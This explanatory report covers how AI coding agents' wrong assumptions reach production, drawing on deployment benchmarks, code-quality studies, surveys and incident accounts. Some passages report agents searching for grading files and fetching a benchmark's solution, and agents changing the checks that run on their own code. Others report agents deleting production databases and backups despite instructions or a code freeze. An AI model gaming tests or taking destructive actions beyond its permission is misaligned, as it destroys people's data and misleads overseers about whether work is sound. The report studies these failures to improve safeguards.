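
In production, a server restarts and both programs start at once:

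| Time | Checkout service | Database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starting | Starting | No traffic yet |
| 3 seconds | Reports "ready" | Still starting | Kubernetes sends customers to the checkout, and their orders fail |
| 25 seconds | Reports "ready" | Accepts connections | Orders succeed |

For 22 seconds, customers reach a service that can't serve them, and Kubernetes has no reason to stop sending them. Kubernetes recommends readiness probes for this situation, in which a program must connect to other services before it can accept traffic. The check has to test the connection:

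```python
@app.get("/ready")
def ready():
    try:
        database.execute("SELECT 1", timeout=1)
    except DatabaseError:
        return "database unavailable", 503
    return "ready", 200
```

To test this, a developer can start the service without a database and expect a 503, then start the database and expect a 200. The original test could not have revealed the problem because the database was always available.

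The new check can also cause unnecessary restarts. The Kubernetes documentation describes a common pattern in which the readiness and liveness probes use the same address, but the liveness probe tolerates more failures. If both probes use the new check, a long database outage makes Kubernetes restart every copy of the checkout, which doesn't repair the database. A separate liveness check that doesn't contact the database avoids these restarts.

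The right definition of "ready" also depends on the service. A checkout is useless without its database, but a catalogue might still show saved product pages. If the catalogue's readiness check requires the database, a short database outage takes every copy out of service and customers see nothing. The agent can't choose the right check unless somebody has decided what the service should do during an outage.

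### FDE-Bench: rebuilding the system from the submitted files

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn finished application code into a running system. One of its 136 tasks includes the problem above, in which a stock-keeping service must report "ready" only while its parts database is reachable. The agent must also arrange storage so that the parts list survives when somebody replaces the database container.

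In 66 tasks, the agent creates a new configuration. In the other 70, it repairs a broken one. For example, someone has renamed the setting that holds a password, and the service no longer starts. Each task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a request, a list of requirements and the application's code. It can build and run the system in a sandbox, usually with a limit of 40 tool calls.
2. When it finishes, the grading program collects only the configuration files, such as Dockerfiles and Kubernetes settings, and deletes the running system.
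3. The grading program adds these files to a clean copy of the project and deploys the system again.
4. Hidden checks test the new system.

This procedure exposes changes that exist only in the agent's sandbox. If the agent started a container by hand or typed a password into the running system, the rebuilt system won't have it.

A small difference between development and deployment can be enough to cause a failure. In one task, the grading program had to fetch the finished image from a registry, a server that stores images. The request mentioned building and deploying the image but not this step. Claude Sonnet 5's image built successfully, but the registry had no image under the name the model had used. Ding and colleagues consider the omission a defect in the task, though the other six models got past this step.

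The checks form four layers:

- **Build:** the images build and follow any rules about their contents.
- **Readiness:** every part starts and stays ready for a set time.
- **Behaviour:** the service handles requests correctly, and any alerts go off during a fault but not otherwise.
- **Conformance:** the system has the required number of copies, doesn't run with administrator rights and contains no passwords in plain text.

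A layer passes only if all its checks pass. With *b*, *r*, *e* and *c* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, in the order above, the score is:

0.25 × (*b* + *br* + *bre* + *brc*)

A system that doesn't build scores 0, and one that builds but never becomes ready scores 0.25. A system that becomes ready and follows the rules but handles a request wrongly scores 0.75. The task counts as solved only if the system passes all four layers.

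Ding and colleagues also submitted empty health checks to see whether they could pass the grading. The empty checks passed the readiness layer but solved none of the tasks, because later checks sent real requests. A deployment test that stops when Kubernetes reports "ready" would likewise miss the faulty checkout.

### Where the deployments failed

The seven models solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks, and all of them did better at repairing configurations than at creating them:

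| Model | All tasks | Creating | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% |

The average gap between repairing a broken configuration and creating a new one is 30.7 percentage points. When repairing one, the agent has a visible fault to investigate and a design that is mostly right, while creating one requires many choices. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much an existing configuration helps. Each model also attempted each task only once.

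Readiness was the most common stage of failure, with 110 of the 313 unsuccessful runs. This is partly because it comes early, as the share of runs that failed at each stage shows:

| Stage | Runs that got this far | Failed here | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 952 | 52 | 5% |
| Readiness | 900 | 110 | 12% |
| Behaviour | 790 | 97 | 12% |
| Conformance | 693 | 54 | 8% |

The proportion of built systems that failed to start was about the same as the proportion of started systems that behaved wrongly. Getting a service to run therefore removes only some of the risk.

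Of the unsuccessful runs, 103 ended when the agent ran out of steps or time, and 203 ended with the agent submitting its work as finished. Those 203 include 49 of the 54 conformance failures, perhaps because a system that runs with too many rights or contains a readable password shows no symptoms. The counts don't include how many of these systems had worked in the agent's sandbox, so it is unclear how often the rebuild itself exposed the fault.

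Health monitoring was the easiest part for the models, although Ding and colleagues had expected it to be the hardest. The models solved an average of 73.1% of those tasks, compared with 67.1% of the tasks on building containers and 65.2% of those on running and connecting them. Agents can evidently write many useful health checks when the requirements define what "healthy" means. The benchmark doesn't show how often they would work out that definition themselves, because its requirements state the behaviour that the checks test.

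The models also failed on different tasks, and 92.6% of the set was solved by at least one of them, well above the best single model's result. The ten tasks that none of them solved all involved creating a configuration. Claude Opus 5, which was not in the main comparison, solved earlier versions of four of those ten.

### An engineer directing the model

Ding and colleagues asked a junior deployment engineer to complete 25 of the tasks by directing Claude Sonnet 5. The engineer solved 23 (92%), while the model alone solved 18 (72%). Their results differed on seven tasks, and the engineer did better on six of them. With so few tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

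The engineer worked in Claude Code, while the model alone had a simpler program with four tools, so some of the improvement may come from the software. Ding and colleagues also didn't record how long the engineer took. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and doesn't show which decisions led to the improvement.

The engineer failed twice, both times at the conformance stage, where the system works but breaks a rule. The engineer also solved a task outside the 25, the one with the unmentioned registry step.

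### InfraBench: does the repair survive a restart?

A system can work when tested and fail when it next restarts. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this by giving 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks on running systems, such as recovering a database, restoring a failed storage array and repairing a network connection. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, averaged 89.2% but got a perfect result in only 77.8% of its attempts.

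Gao and colleagues grouped the individual checks by what they tested:

| Group | Checks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate repair works | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts through a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent cleaned up afterwards | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

In a typical repair that doesn't last, the agent corrects a network setting but never saves it to the configuration file. The connection works immediately, and any test confirms it. At the next restart, perhaps weeks after the agent reported success, the machine loads the old setting and the fault returns.

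Each of the three percentages covers a different mix of tasks, so they don't follow the same repairs through successive stages. All the cleanup checks come from only two tasks. Agents passed 188 of 432 in one, which involved the job scheduler Slurm, and 1 of 54 in the other. Agents were therefore weak at cleanup in these two tasks, but the low figure isn't an estimate for deployment work in general.

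Inspecting a system can also change it. One task requires the agent to recover data from an SQLite database's log. Opening the database before copying the log can make SQLite process the log and discard the pages needed for the recovery. Agents made this kind of mistake at least once with 13 of the 18 combinations. Opening the database first would be harmless on a development machine with disposable data.

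Some agents also searched for the grading files, mostly in this database task, and one fetched the published solution. Gao and colleagues kept these attempts in the results, so scores on that task may be too high.

### Does deployment explain the low success on serving code?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 25% success rate on code for the systems that run its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes the figure as an estimate for inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

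Task length may not be the main reason agents did poorly on serving code. They did better on long tasks in general, completing 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

Serving code has to run on particular hardware and handle heavy traffic, and a small test may not reproduce either condition. Changes may therefore fail because production differs from development, but the success rate isn't enough to confirm this. They may also fail because the code is specialised or because they affect many parts of a large program.

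Models show a similar weakness on public projects. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 36 large changes to the software that trains and runs AI models. Each model completed just one of the ten changes to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. On the 19 training tasks, success rates ranged from 26.3% to 52.6%.

Deng and colleagues traced some failures to a difference in how the code ran. By default, a program sends operations to the graphics processor one at a time. To save time, developers can record a sequence of operations as a "CUDA graph" and replay it. The replay doesn't rerun the surrounding Python code, so it skips any Python step that should happen every time, such as updating a counter. A test run in the default mode would pass even though the counter doesn't update during replay.

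On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of the submitted changes had an error that appeared only in a particular running mode, compared with 15% on the other tasks. None of the errors on the CUDA graph tasks appeared in the default mode.

The agents' tests seldom covered the demands of production. The agents wrote tests in 94 of the 103 runs with detailed records, but fewer than 2% of the 5,532 assertions measured memory, time or network traffic. When Deng and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to measure these and to repeat its tests with CUDA graphs on, among other checks, it solved 10 of the 19 training tasks instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

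These results make it plausible that untested running conditions contribute to OpenAI's low figure, but the results come from different software. Such conditions also can't explain most of the failures in *InfraDev* itself, where the most common errors were structural, such as code that didn't run or didn't fit the functions around it.

### Changing the code and its infrastructure together

New features often need changes to both the application and the files that build or deploy it. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines what happened to such changes in open-source projects, using two collections of pull requests from June and July 2025, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. In each collection, about 4.5% of the coding agents' pull requests changed both kinds of file.

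Changes that affect both tend to be larger, so comparing simple averages would be misleading. Soualhi and Suleiman instead paired each one with a pull request that changed only application code. The two had to come from the same agent, affect the same kind of component, use the same group of programming languages and change a similar number of application files. They also had to match on whether they changed test files.

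This method isolates the effect of the infrastructure files only if the paired pull requests don't differ in other important ways. The researchers couldn't match pull requests by purpose, so a bug fix might be paired with a new feature. They also left out about 30% of the mixed pull requests because they had no suitable match.

The two collections gave different results:

| | AIDev (687 pairs) | MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) |
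|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge, application only | 3.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Median time to merge, application and infrastructure | 16.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Merged without outside comments or review, application only | 47.2% | 42.5% |
| Merged without outside comments or review, application and infrastructure | 43.1% | 56.2% |

In AIDev, changes that included infrastructure files took about 3.2 times as long to merge, after further adjustments for size and project popularity. But the median difference within pairs was only 0.84 hours, so most changes were not delayed by close to 13 hours. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant difference in merge time.

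The lack of review is more relevant to wrong assumptions. About half of the agents' mixed changes entered the project without a comment or review from anyone but the author, though the person who ran the agent may have checked them privately. In MOSAIC-3M, 73.4% of people's own mixed changes received a formal review, compared with 36.2% of the agents'.

In AIDev, 77% of the mixed changes altered the files that define a project's automated builds and tests. If an agent changes both the application and the checks that run on it, a pass is weaker evidence that the application works, because the agent may have removed or altered the check that would have failed. A similar problem occurs when an agent writes tests from its own misreading of a request.

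Only about 10% of the mixed changes in AIDev affected the files that set up servers and other resources, so the study's findings apply more to automated builds than to production machines. The study also covers only accepted pull requests, and it measures delays and reviews rather than later failures.

### Setups that only one company has

Most of this evidence comes from common tools set up to resemble production. FDE-Bench uses Docker, Compose and Kubernetes to run new applications modelled on popular kinds of web service. It has no real passwords or customers, and Ding and colleagues warn that its scores don't carry over to live systems with real traffic and company procedures. InfraBench doesn't yet include the managed cloud services that many companies use. Soualhi and Suleiman studied public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, so their results may not apply to private company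 systems.

There is therefore much less evidence on one-off setups. An unusual setup might be harder because the model has seen few similar examples, or because the rules exist only in an engineer's memory. But an agent may be able to learn local conventions from the company's existing files. None of these studies separates the two effects by deploying the same change in both a common and an unusual setup.

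Two InfraBench tasks come closest to this problem. One involves a damaged cluster running Ceph, a system that stores data across many machines. Agents could repair the visible configuration but still miss a recovery speed limit stored separately for one device. Overlooked settings of this kind affected at least one attempt with 15 of the 18 combinations.

The other recreates an incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity didn't match the one in a central registry, so users couldn't fetch their data. Some agents saw the status "approved" and didn't check the identity behind it. Others corrected the identity but made another server unreachable. The strongest attempts restored access and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left a marker in place showing the incident was still open. One attempt by Grok 4.5 closed the incident properly, but no combination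 did so on all three attempts.

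## How often do these failures reach production, and how do they show themselves there?

Most benchmarks end before anyone uses the software. Researchers have to follow real code changes for months to learn what happens in production, and few organisations record which parts of their code a model wrote.

An agent's wrong assumption can harm a live system in two ways. The agent may write a defect into the code, which can go unnoticed for months. If it has access to the live system, it may also act on the assumption directly, for example by deleting a database, causing immediate damage. Most of the statistics concern the code that agents write, while the best-known incidents involve agents with live access.

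### Why a defect can wait

A latent defect causes a failure only when the software meets a condition that the tests and early use didn't include. These are some invented examples for the online shop:

| Condition | Defect | When it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rare input | The delivery label has room for 40 characters | A customer with a longer address places an order |
| Heavy load | Each order uses a database connection for ten seconds, and the database allows 100 at once | More than ten orders a second arrive during a sale |
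| Timing | The program checks the stock and subtracts the item in separate steps | Two customers buy the last item at the same moment |
| Old data | The tax calculation needs every customer's country | A customer returns who registered before the shop stored countries |
| Scheduled job | The program sends invoices on the 30th of each month | February |

Failures caused by rare inputs can take months to appear in production. Suppose one order in 100,000 has an address that is too long for the code to handle. A test with 500 randomly chosen orders has about a 0.5% chance of including one. A shop with 1,000 orders a day will wait 100 days on average for the first failure. It has a 74% chance of getting through the first month without one, so a month without failures after a release is weak evidence that the code is correct.

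Failures under heavy load are harder to predict because several conditions may have to coincide. Microsoft 365 had such a failure on 12 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a latent Windows defect made the gateway servers for Exchange Online, its email service, stop responding. The defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in the standard Windows deployment. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

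A Microsoft 365 outage hit 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), a developer's commentary on Microsoft's initial report, attributes the outage to a defect in a fix that was released in July and did no harm for over three months. As servers failed, the system moved their users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so although the case shows that a defect can go months in production without causing harm, it is not evidence of how often AI-written code contains such defects.

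### Google's study of 3.52 million changes

The largest study of AI code in production is Google's *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Google's tools record where each piece of code came from as developers work. The study used these records, which cover 3.52 million changes in many programming languages between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the AI-generated share of code with a known origin, counting everything from short completions to the work of agents, rose from 29.0% to 68.6%.

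The comparison of AI and human code uses only C++, with a sample that includes about 350,000 changes. The following figures show how the AI-generated changes compared with the human-written ones:

| Outcome | AI-generated relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Build failures (the changed program doesn't build) | About 1.3 times |
| Errors found by sanitizers, which watch a running program for faults such as misuse of memory | About 1.3 times |
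| Blocking review threads, which the developer must resolve before submitting | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Reverts (developers undo the change after merging it) | About 0.9 times |

These ratios don't adjust for the size of the changes. The median AI-generated change affected 89 lines, compared with 33 for a human one, and reviewers have more to object to in a larger change. The 1.92 figure shows that each AI change took more of the reviewers' effort, but not that they found AI code worse line by line.

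The difference in size makes the lower revert rate more impressive, since a larger change has more places to go wrong. But AI changes also contained a higher proportion of new code (a median of 83%, compared with 60%). New code may be less likely to break existing features, especially if little else depends on it yet.

Tran and colleagues also tracked the computing resources that individual functions used in production, as a share of each application's total. They compared functions with similar amounts of editing:

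| Use at the end of the study, relative to the start | Mostly AI-written functions | Mostly human-written functions |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 1.31 times | 1.25 times |
| Memory | 1.36 times | 1.25 times |

The AI-written functions used about 5% more processor time and 8% more memory than the human-written ones, probably partly because they contained about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to shared libraries, which specialists have already optimised. The AI code also had 39% more warnings about unnecessary copying and memory allocation for its size. Warnings about correctness and safety were 6% less common than in human code.

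This is an observational study, so developers may have used AI more on functions whose workload was already growing. The data also combine early completion tools with later agents, and the researchers couldn't separate the models. The results cover a year of changing tools at Google and don't measure the quality of code from a current agent.

### What a low revert rate leaves out

Google's revert rate covers only changes that have passed its unusually strong checks. Suppose 10 of every 100 human changes and 13 of every 100 AI changes contain an error that Google's builds and reviewers would catch. None of these errors would reach production at Google, but all of them would in a project without such checks, where the AI changes would cause 30% more failures than the human ones. Google's build failures and review threads may therefore be a better guide to a weakly tested project's risk than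 its reverts are. Soualhi and Suleiman found that many public projects have much lighter review than Google.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a failure, trace it to one change and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. Reverting works well for a feature that breaks an hour after release, but less well for a defect that appears months later, when other code may depend on the change. In November, according to Woodruff, Microsoft couldn't use its normal methods of reversing a change because the faulty one was months old. Developers usually write a new fix in such cases, and a count of reverts doesn't include it.

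Slow harm may never lead to a revert. Few teams would undo a working feature because it uses 8% more memory, and nobody will undo a wrong discount if no customer complains. Reviewers at Google didn't reliably stop the inefficient code either. Tran and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a review or its number of rounds and whether inefficient AI code got through.

### Errors that stay in public projects

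Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked AI code in 6,299 public GitHub projects. They collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that carried an explicit sign of one of five assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They ran static analysis, which checks code for known bad patterns without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They counted an issue as new if it was on a line the commit had changed, and checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the project.

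About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue:

| Type of issue | Number | Share of all issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells, which make code harder to maintain | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 (8.5%) |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 (0.5%) |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 (1.7%) |

The correctness issues were concentrated in a few commits, averaging nearly 18 per affected commit. Most were names that the program used but never defined. One such mistake can produce many warnings, so the number of affected commits is a better measure of how often these mistakes happen than the number of issues.

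An undefined name can be a latent defect in Python, because the program may run normally until it reaches the faulty line. Devin introduced one in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites. In simplified form:

```python
async def generate_text(url, max_urls=None):
    return await start_job(url, max_urls=max_urls, cache=cache)
```

Nothing defines `cache`, so every call to this function fails, while the rest of the program works. A single test of the function would have exposed the error, but the error stayed in the project for 42 days. In another project, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024. The request works as long as the other server responds, but if that server stops responding, the program may wait forever. The fault was still there when the researchers checked the latest version.

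Of the 464,900 issues that could be tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most issues fairly soon and leave many of the rest alone, although the two age groups come from different commits. Issues also counted as removed when somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file for another reason.

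AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

The study doesn't compare AI commits with human ones, so it can't show that AI code is worse. A manual check of 99 issues also found errors in the measurements. About 86% of the issues were real, and in about 85% of cases the program had correctly determined whether the issue was still present.

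Static analysis also misses most errors that come from misunderstanding a request. For example, code that discounts single items instead of the whole cart breaks no general programming rule, so it produces no warning. The 0.5% figure for commits with correctness issues therefore doesn't estimate how many commits contain a wrong assumption.

### Incidents at WhatsApp

A report from WhatsApp comes closer to the kinds of error that static analysis misses. Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2025), in *WhatsCode*, describe 25 months with an internal AI development system that produced more than 3,000 accepted changes. From their analysis of production incidents, they identify four main categories of failure:

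- misinterpreted context
- subtle errors in logic
- unintended side effects
- invented solutions

Mao and colleagues explain that AI-generated code can pass basic checks but contain faulty logic that fails only under particular conditions. They don't report how many incidents fell into each category, so their list doesn't show which problem is most common.

They also mention that AI-generated and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, but give no figures. Engineers took over and revised the AI's work in about 40% of cases, so equal rates would partly reflect those corrections. Like Google's revert rate, this gives little sign that AI code that people carefully check and correct causes more sudden failures than human code.

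### What engineering leaders report

Surveys give a much more alarming picture. In the summer of 2026, Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software. It did so on behalf of Undo, which sells debugging technology (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had, in the previous six months, had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

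Three other companies with products in this area have published similar results:

- Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders by the research firm Censuswide. Besides the 89% in the title, one in four said that AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage.
- In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), most respondents rated AI code above human code at review, but 78% reported more incidents after release.
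- Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 leaders responsible for running software. It puts the share of AI-generated code that needs manual debugging in production, even after passing quality checks, at 43%.

The sponsors all benefit if customers worry about AI code, though that doesn't make the answers false. A bigger problem is that the 81% and 89% figures count organisations with at least one incident, so they say little about the risk of a single change. If each AI change has a probability *r* of causing an incident and a company releases *n* of them, the chance of at least one incident is:

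1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If one in every 1,200 AI changes causes an incident, a company that releases 2,000 of them in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident. Large companies would probably give a similar answer about human code, but the published results don't include that comparison. The respondents also had to decide for themselves what "linked to" meant.

Another autumn survey helps explain how errors get through review, although it didn't measure outages. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. 47% of respondents said their organisation relied on agents to review code those agents had written. An agent that misread a request may misread it the same way when it reviews the result.

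Data from companies' own systems would be better evidence than recollections. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily. This may seem to contradict Google's revert rate partly because pull requests tend to be larger when developers use AI, so each one has more chances to cause an incident. The analysis also measures incidents rather than reverts, and may include many companies with weaker checks than Google's.

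### When an agent has live access

An agent that can change a production system can cause an outage without writing faulty code. In three documented cases, agents deleted important data.

**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. During a routine task, an agent in the code editor Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that some login credentials didn't match. It assumed that deleting a database volume, the storage that holds the data, was an acceptable fix. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. Woodruff adds that the same command deleted every backup of the volume. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

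The agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. When Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked for an explanation, it replied that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". A model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't show what led to its decision, so the reply is weaker evidence than the deletion itself. The account comes only from Crane, and Mallett quotes no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

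**The Windows junctions.** SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises a TechRadar report, describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock options. One of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment. That environment contained junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to folders somewhere else. A simplified version might look like this:

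```text
test_environment\
    settings\
    data\  ->  C:\project\data
```

The agent treated everything under the test folder as part of the test environment. When it cleared the folder, it followed the junctions into the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. Clearing the folder would have been safe if it had held copies. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't recover earlier versions. The report doesn't name the agent or include a response from its maker.

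In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted data from a user's production database. Replit is an online service on which users build and run applications with the agent. Woodruff, who doesn't name the company, mentions that this happened during an explicit code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The wrong assumption was partly in the product's design, which let the agent develop an application without properly separating test data from real data.

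Replit acknowledged the problem. According to *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026), the company restored the data, separated development and production databases by default, and stopped the agent from reaching production data during development.

In all three cases, the agent had enough access to cause a serious loss within a single job by acting on a wrong assumption. These incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they became news for being dramatic and nobody has published how many agents work with similar access and do no damage.

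### Can anyone tell whether AI caused an outage?

Two disputes involving Amazon show how difficult this can be. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services, failed in one region. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed Amazon employees said the 13-hour outage happened because Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

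Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and denied that AI was the cause. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the event extremely limited and said it had since added safeguards such as mandatory peer review for production access.

The two accounts of what happened may be compatible. An agent could have chosen the destructive action, and the permissions could have allowed it. If so, the outage required both. Amazon treats the permissions as the cause because it expects them to contain any mistake, whoever makes it. But although a person could have made the same mistake, that doesn't show that a person would have.

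The second dispute concerns several failures of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. In one, more than 22,000 users reported problems, according to Fortune (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of it, reported that the phrase was removed before staff met to discuss the outages.

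Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

Even if Amazon's account is complete, this is a clear example of a wrong assumption reaching production. The tool treated an old page as current, the engineer trusted the answer, and nothing exposed the mistake in time. The incident would be included in a survey question about incidents "linked to" AI tools, but not in a count of outages caused by AI-written code.

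Companies that sell AI tools, such as Amazon, have a reason to blame failures on something other than the AI. People can also be biased towards blaming the AI. At WhatsApp, Mao and colleagues noticed that people tended to explain a human error by the circumstances, but to treat an AI error as a failure of the whole approach.

The origin of code with latent defects may also be unclear. A developer may rewrite half of an agent's function, and another agent may change it again months later. Most companies don't have records as detailed as Google's, and the signs that Liu, Widyasari and colleagues relied on exist only when a tool or developer leaves them.

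Tracing an outage to a line written by a model doesn't show that AI made the outage more likely. If AI writes 69% of a company's changes and those changes are as reliable as human ones, about 69% of the outages caused by faulty changes will involve AI code. AI changes are riskier only if their share of those outages is above 69%, after allowing for differences in the changes' size and purpose.

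## Which checks and workflows catch a wrong assumption before it does damage?

Suppose the online shop still wants its payment retry. The plan wrongly assumes that a payment without a reply never happened and that a single copy of the checkout handles every attempt. The team can catch both mistakes at several points between the request and the full release.

### Writing a specification first

A specification describes in writing what the software must do. Its acceptance criteria are the conditions under which the user will accept the result. In specification-first work, also known as spec-driven development, somebody writes this document before the agent writes any code. A first draft for the retry might be:

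```text
Goal: retry a payment when the payment service doesn't answer.
Acceptance criterion: given a payment that times out, when the shop
retries it successfully, then the order is marked as paid.
```

An agent can meet this criterion and still charge the customer twice. Two more lines would rule that out:

```text
Must never happen: two charges for one order.
Edge case: the service charges the card, but its reply is lost.
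```

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a similar difference. They gave 72 people with some training in requirements one of two small Python tasks, such as suggesting free times for a meeting, and had them use ChatGPT-4o. One group could start prompting immediately. A second first completed a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third completed a fuller one that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program:

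| Specification | Tests failed, on average | Failure rate: rules that must always hold | Failure rate: unsupported assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Light template | 19.7 | 85% | 50% |
| Fuller template | 11.4 | 31% | 24% |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the fuller one by 47.2%. The difference between the groups is clear in a simple comparison but not significant after adjustment for the task and multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.205). Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The model is also old, and the tasks were small.

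People who wrote no specification overestimated their test scores by about 23 percentage points, while those with the fuller template underestimated theirs by about 22. Thinking through what could go wrong seems to have made the template group more cautious about their code, even though it was better.

A specification also gives the agent something to test against. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), writing one test for each stated rule caught 100% of the bugs, while tests from a model told to cover edge cases caught 60%. But the specification and its tests will cover lost replies only if somebody knows about them or looks them up.

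The main drawback is the time it takes people. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 21 practitioners and an examination of 266 software projects. Practitioners reported more reliable agents but also more planning and review, and they used the method mainly for new features. They said they compared the specification with the code when they finished a change but seldom afterwards, so the specification can become outdated without anyone noticing. An agent that later relies on it could make the same mistake as the Amazon tool that gave advice from an old wiki page.

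More elaborate processes haven't shown large gains. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) added checks to every stage of a specification-first process and tested it on 32 features. A model rated quality from 1 to 5, and the average score rose by 0.15. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) tested its own method, which gives agents an outline of the program's structure, and reports that they passed more tests than when they received only a description of the program's behaviour.

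### Confirming the agent's assumptions

The agent can fill the remaining gaps with assumptions, but it can also list them before it starts. For the retry, the list might be:

| Assumption | The agent's evidence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment that times out didn't go through | The user's request | Compare timed-out orders with the payment service's records |
| The payment service accepts idempotency keys | Its documentation | Send the same test payment twice with one key |
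| One copy of the checkout handles every attempt | The development settings | Ask whoever runs production |

The user already believes the first assumption and would probably approve it after a quick look. The last column is therefore the most important, because it gives somebody something to check rather than just approve.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) sets out 40 practices for making expectations explicit. One practitioner quoted in the paper describes the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Another says their team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

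The evidence for such lists is indirect. In experiments, asking questions before coding raised success rates considerably, while planning without a person's input did not. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that for 15 of 20 items across four projects, the first review found a problem serious enough to stop the work. This suggests that early review finds many problems, but the study had no comparison group.

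People can check a short list of assumptions in a few minutes, but they will probably skim one with fifty entries. Either list also leaves out any assumption that the agent fails to identify.

### Instruction files kept in the project

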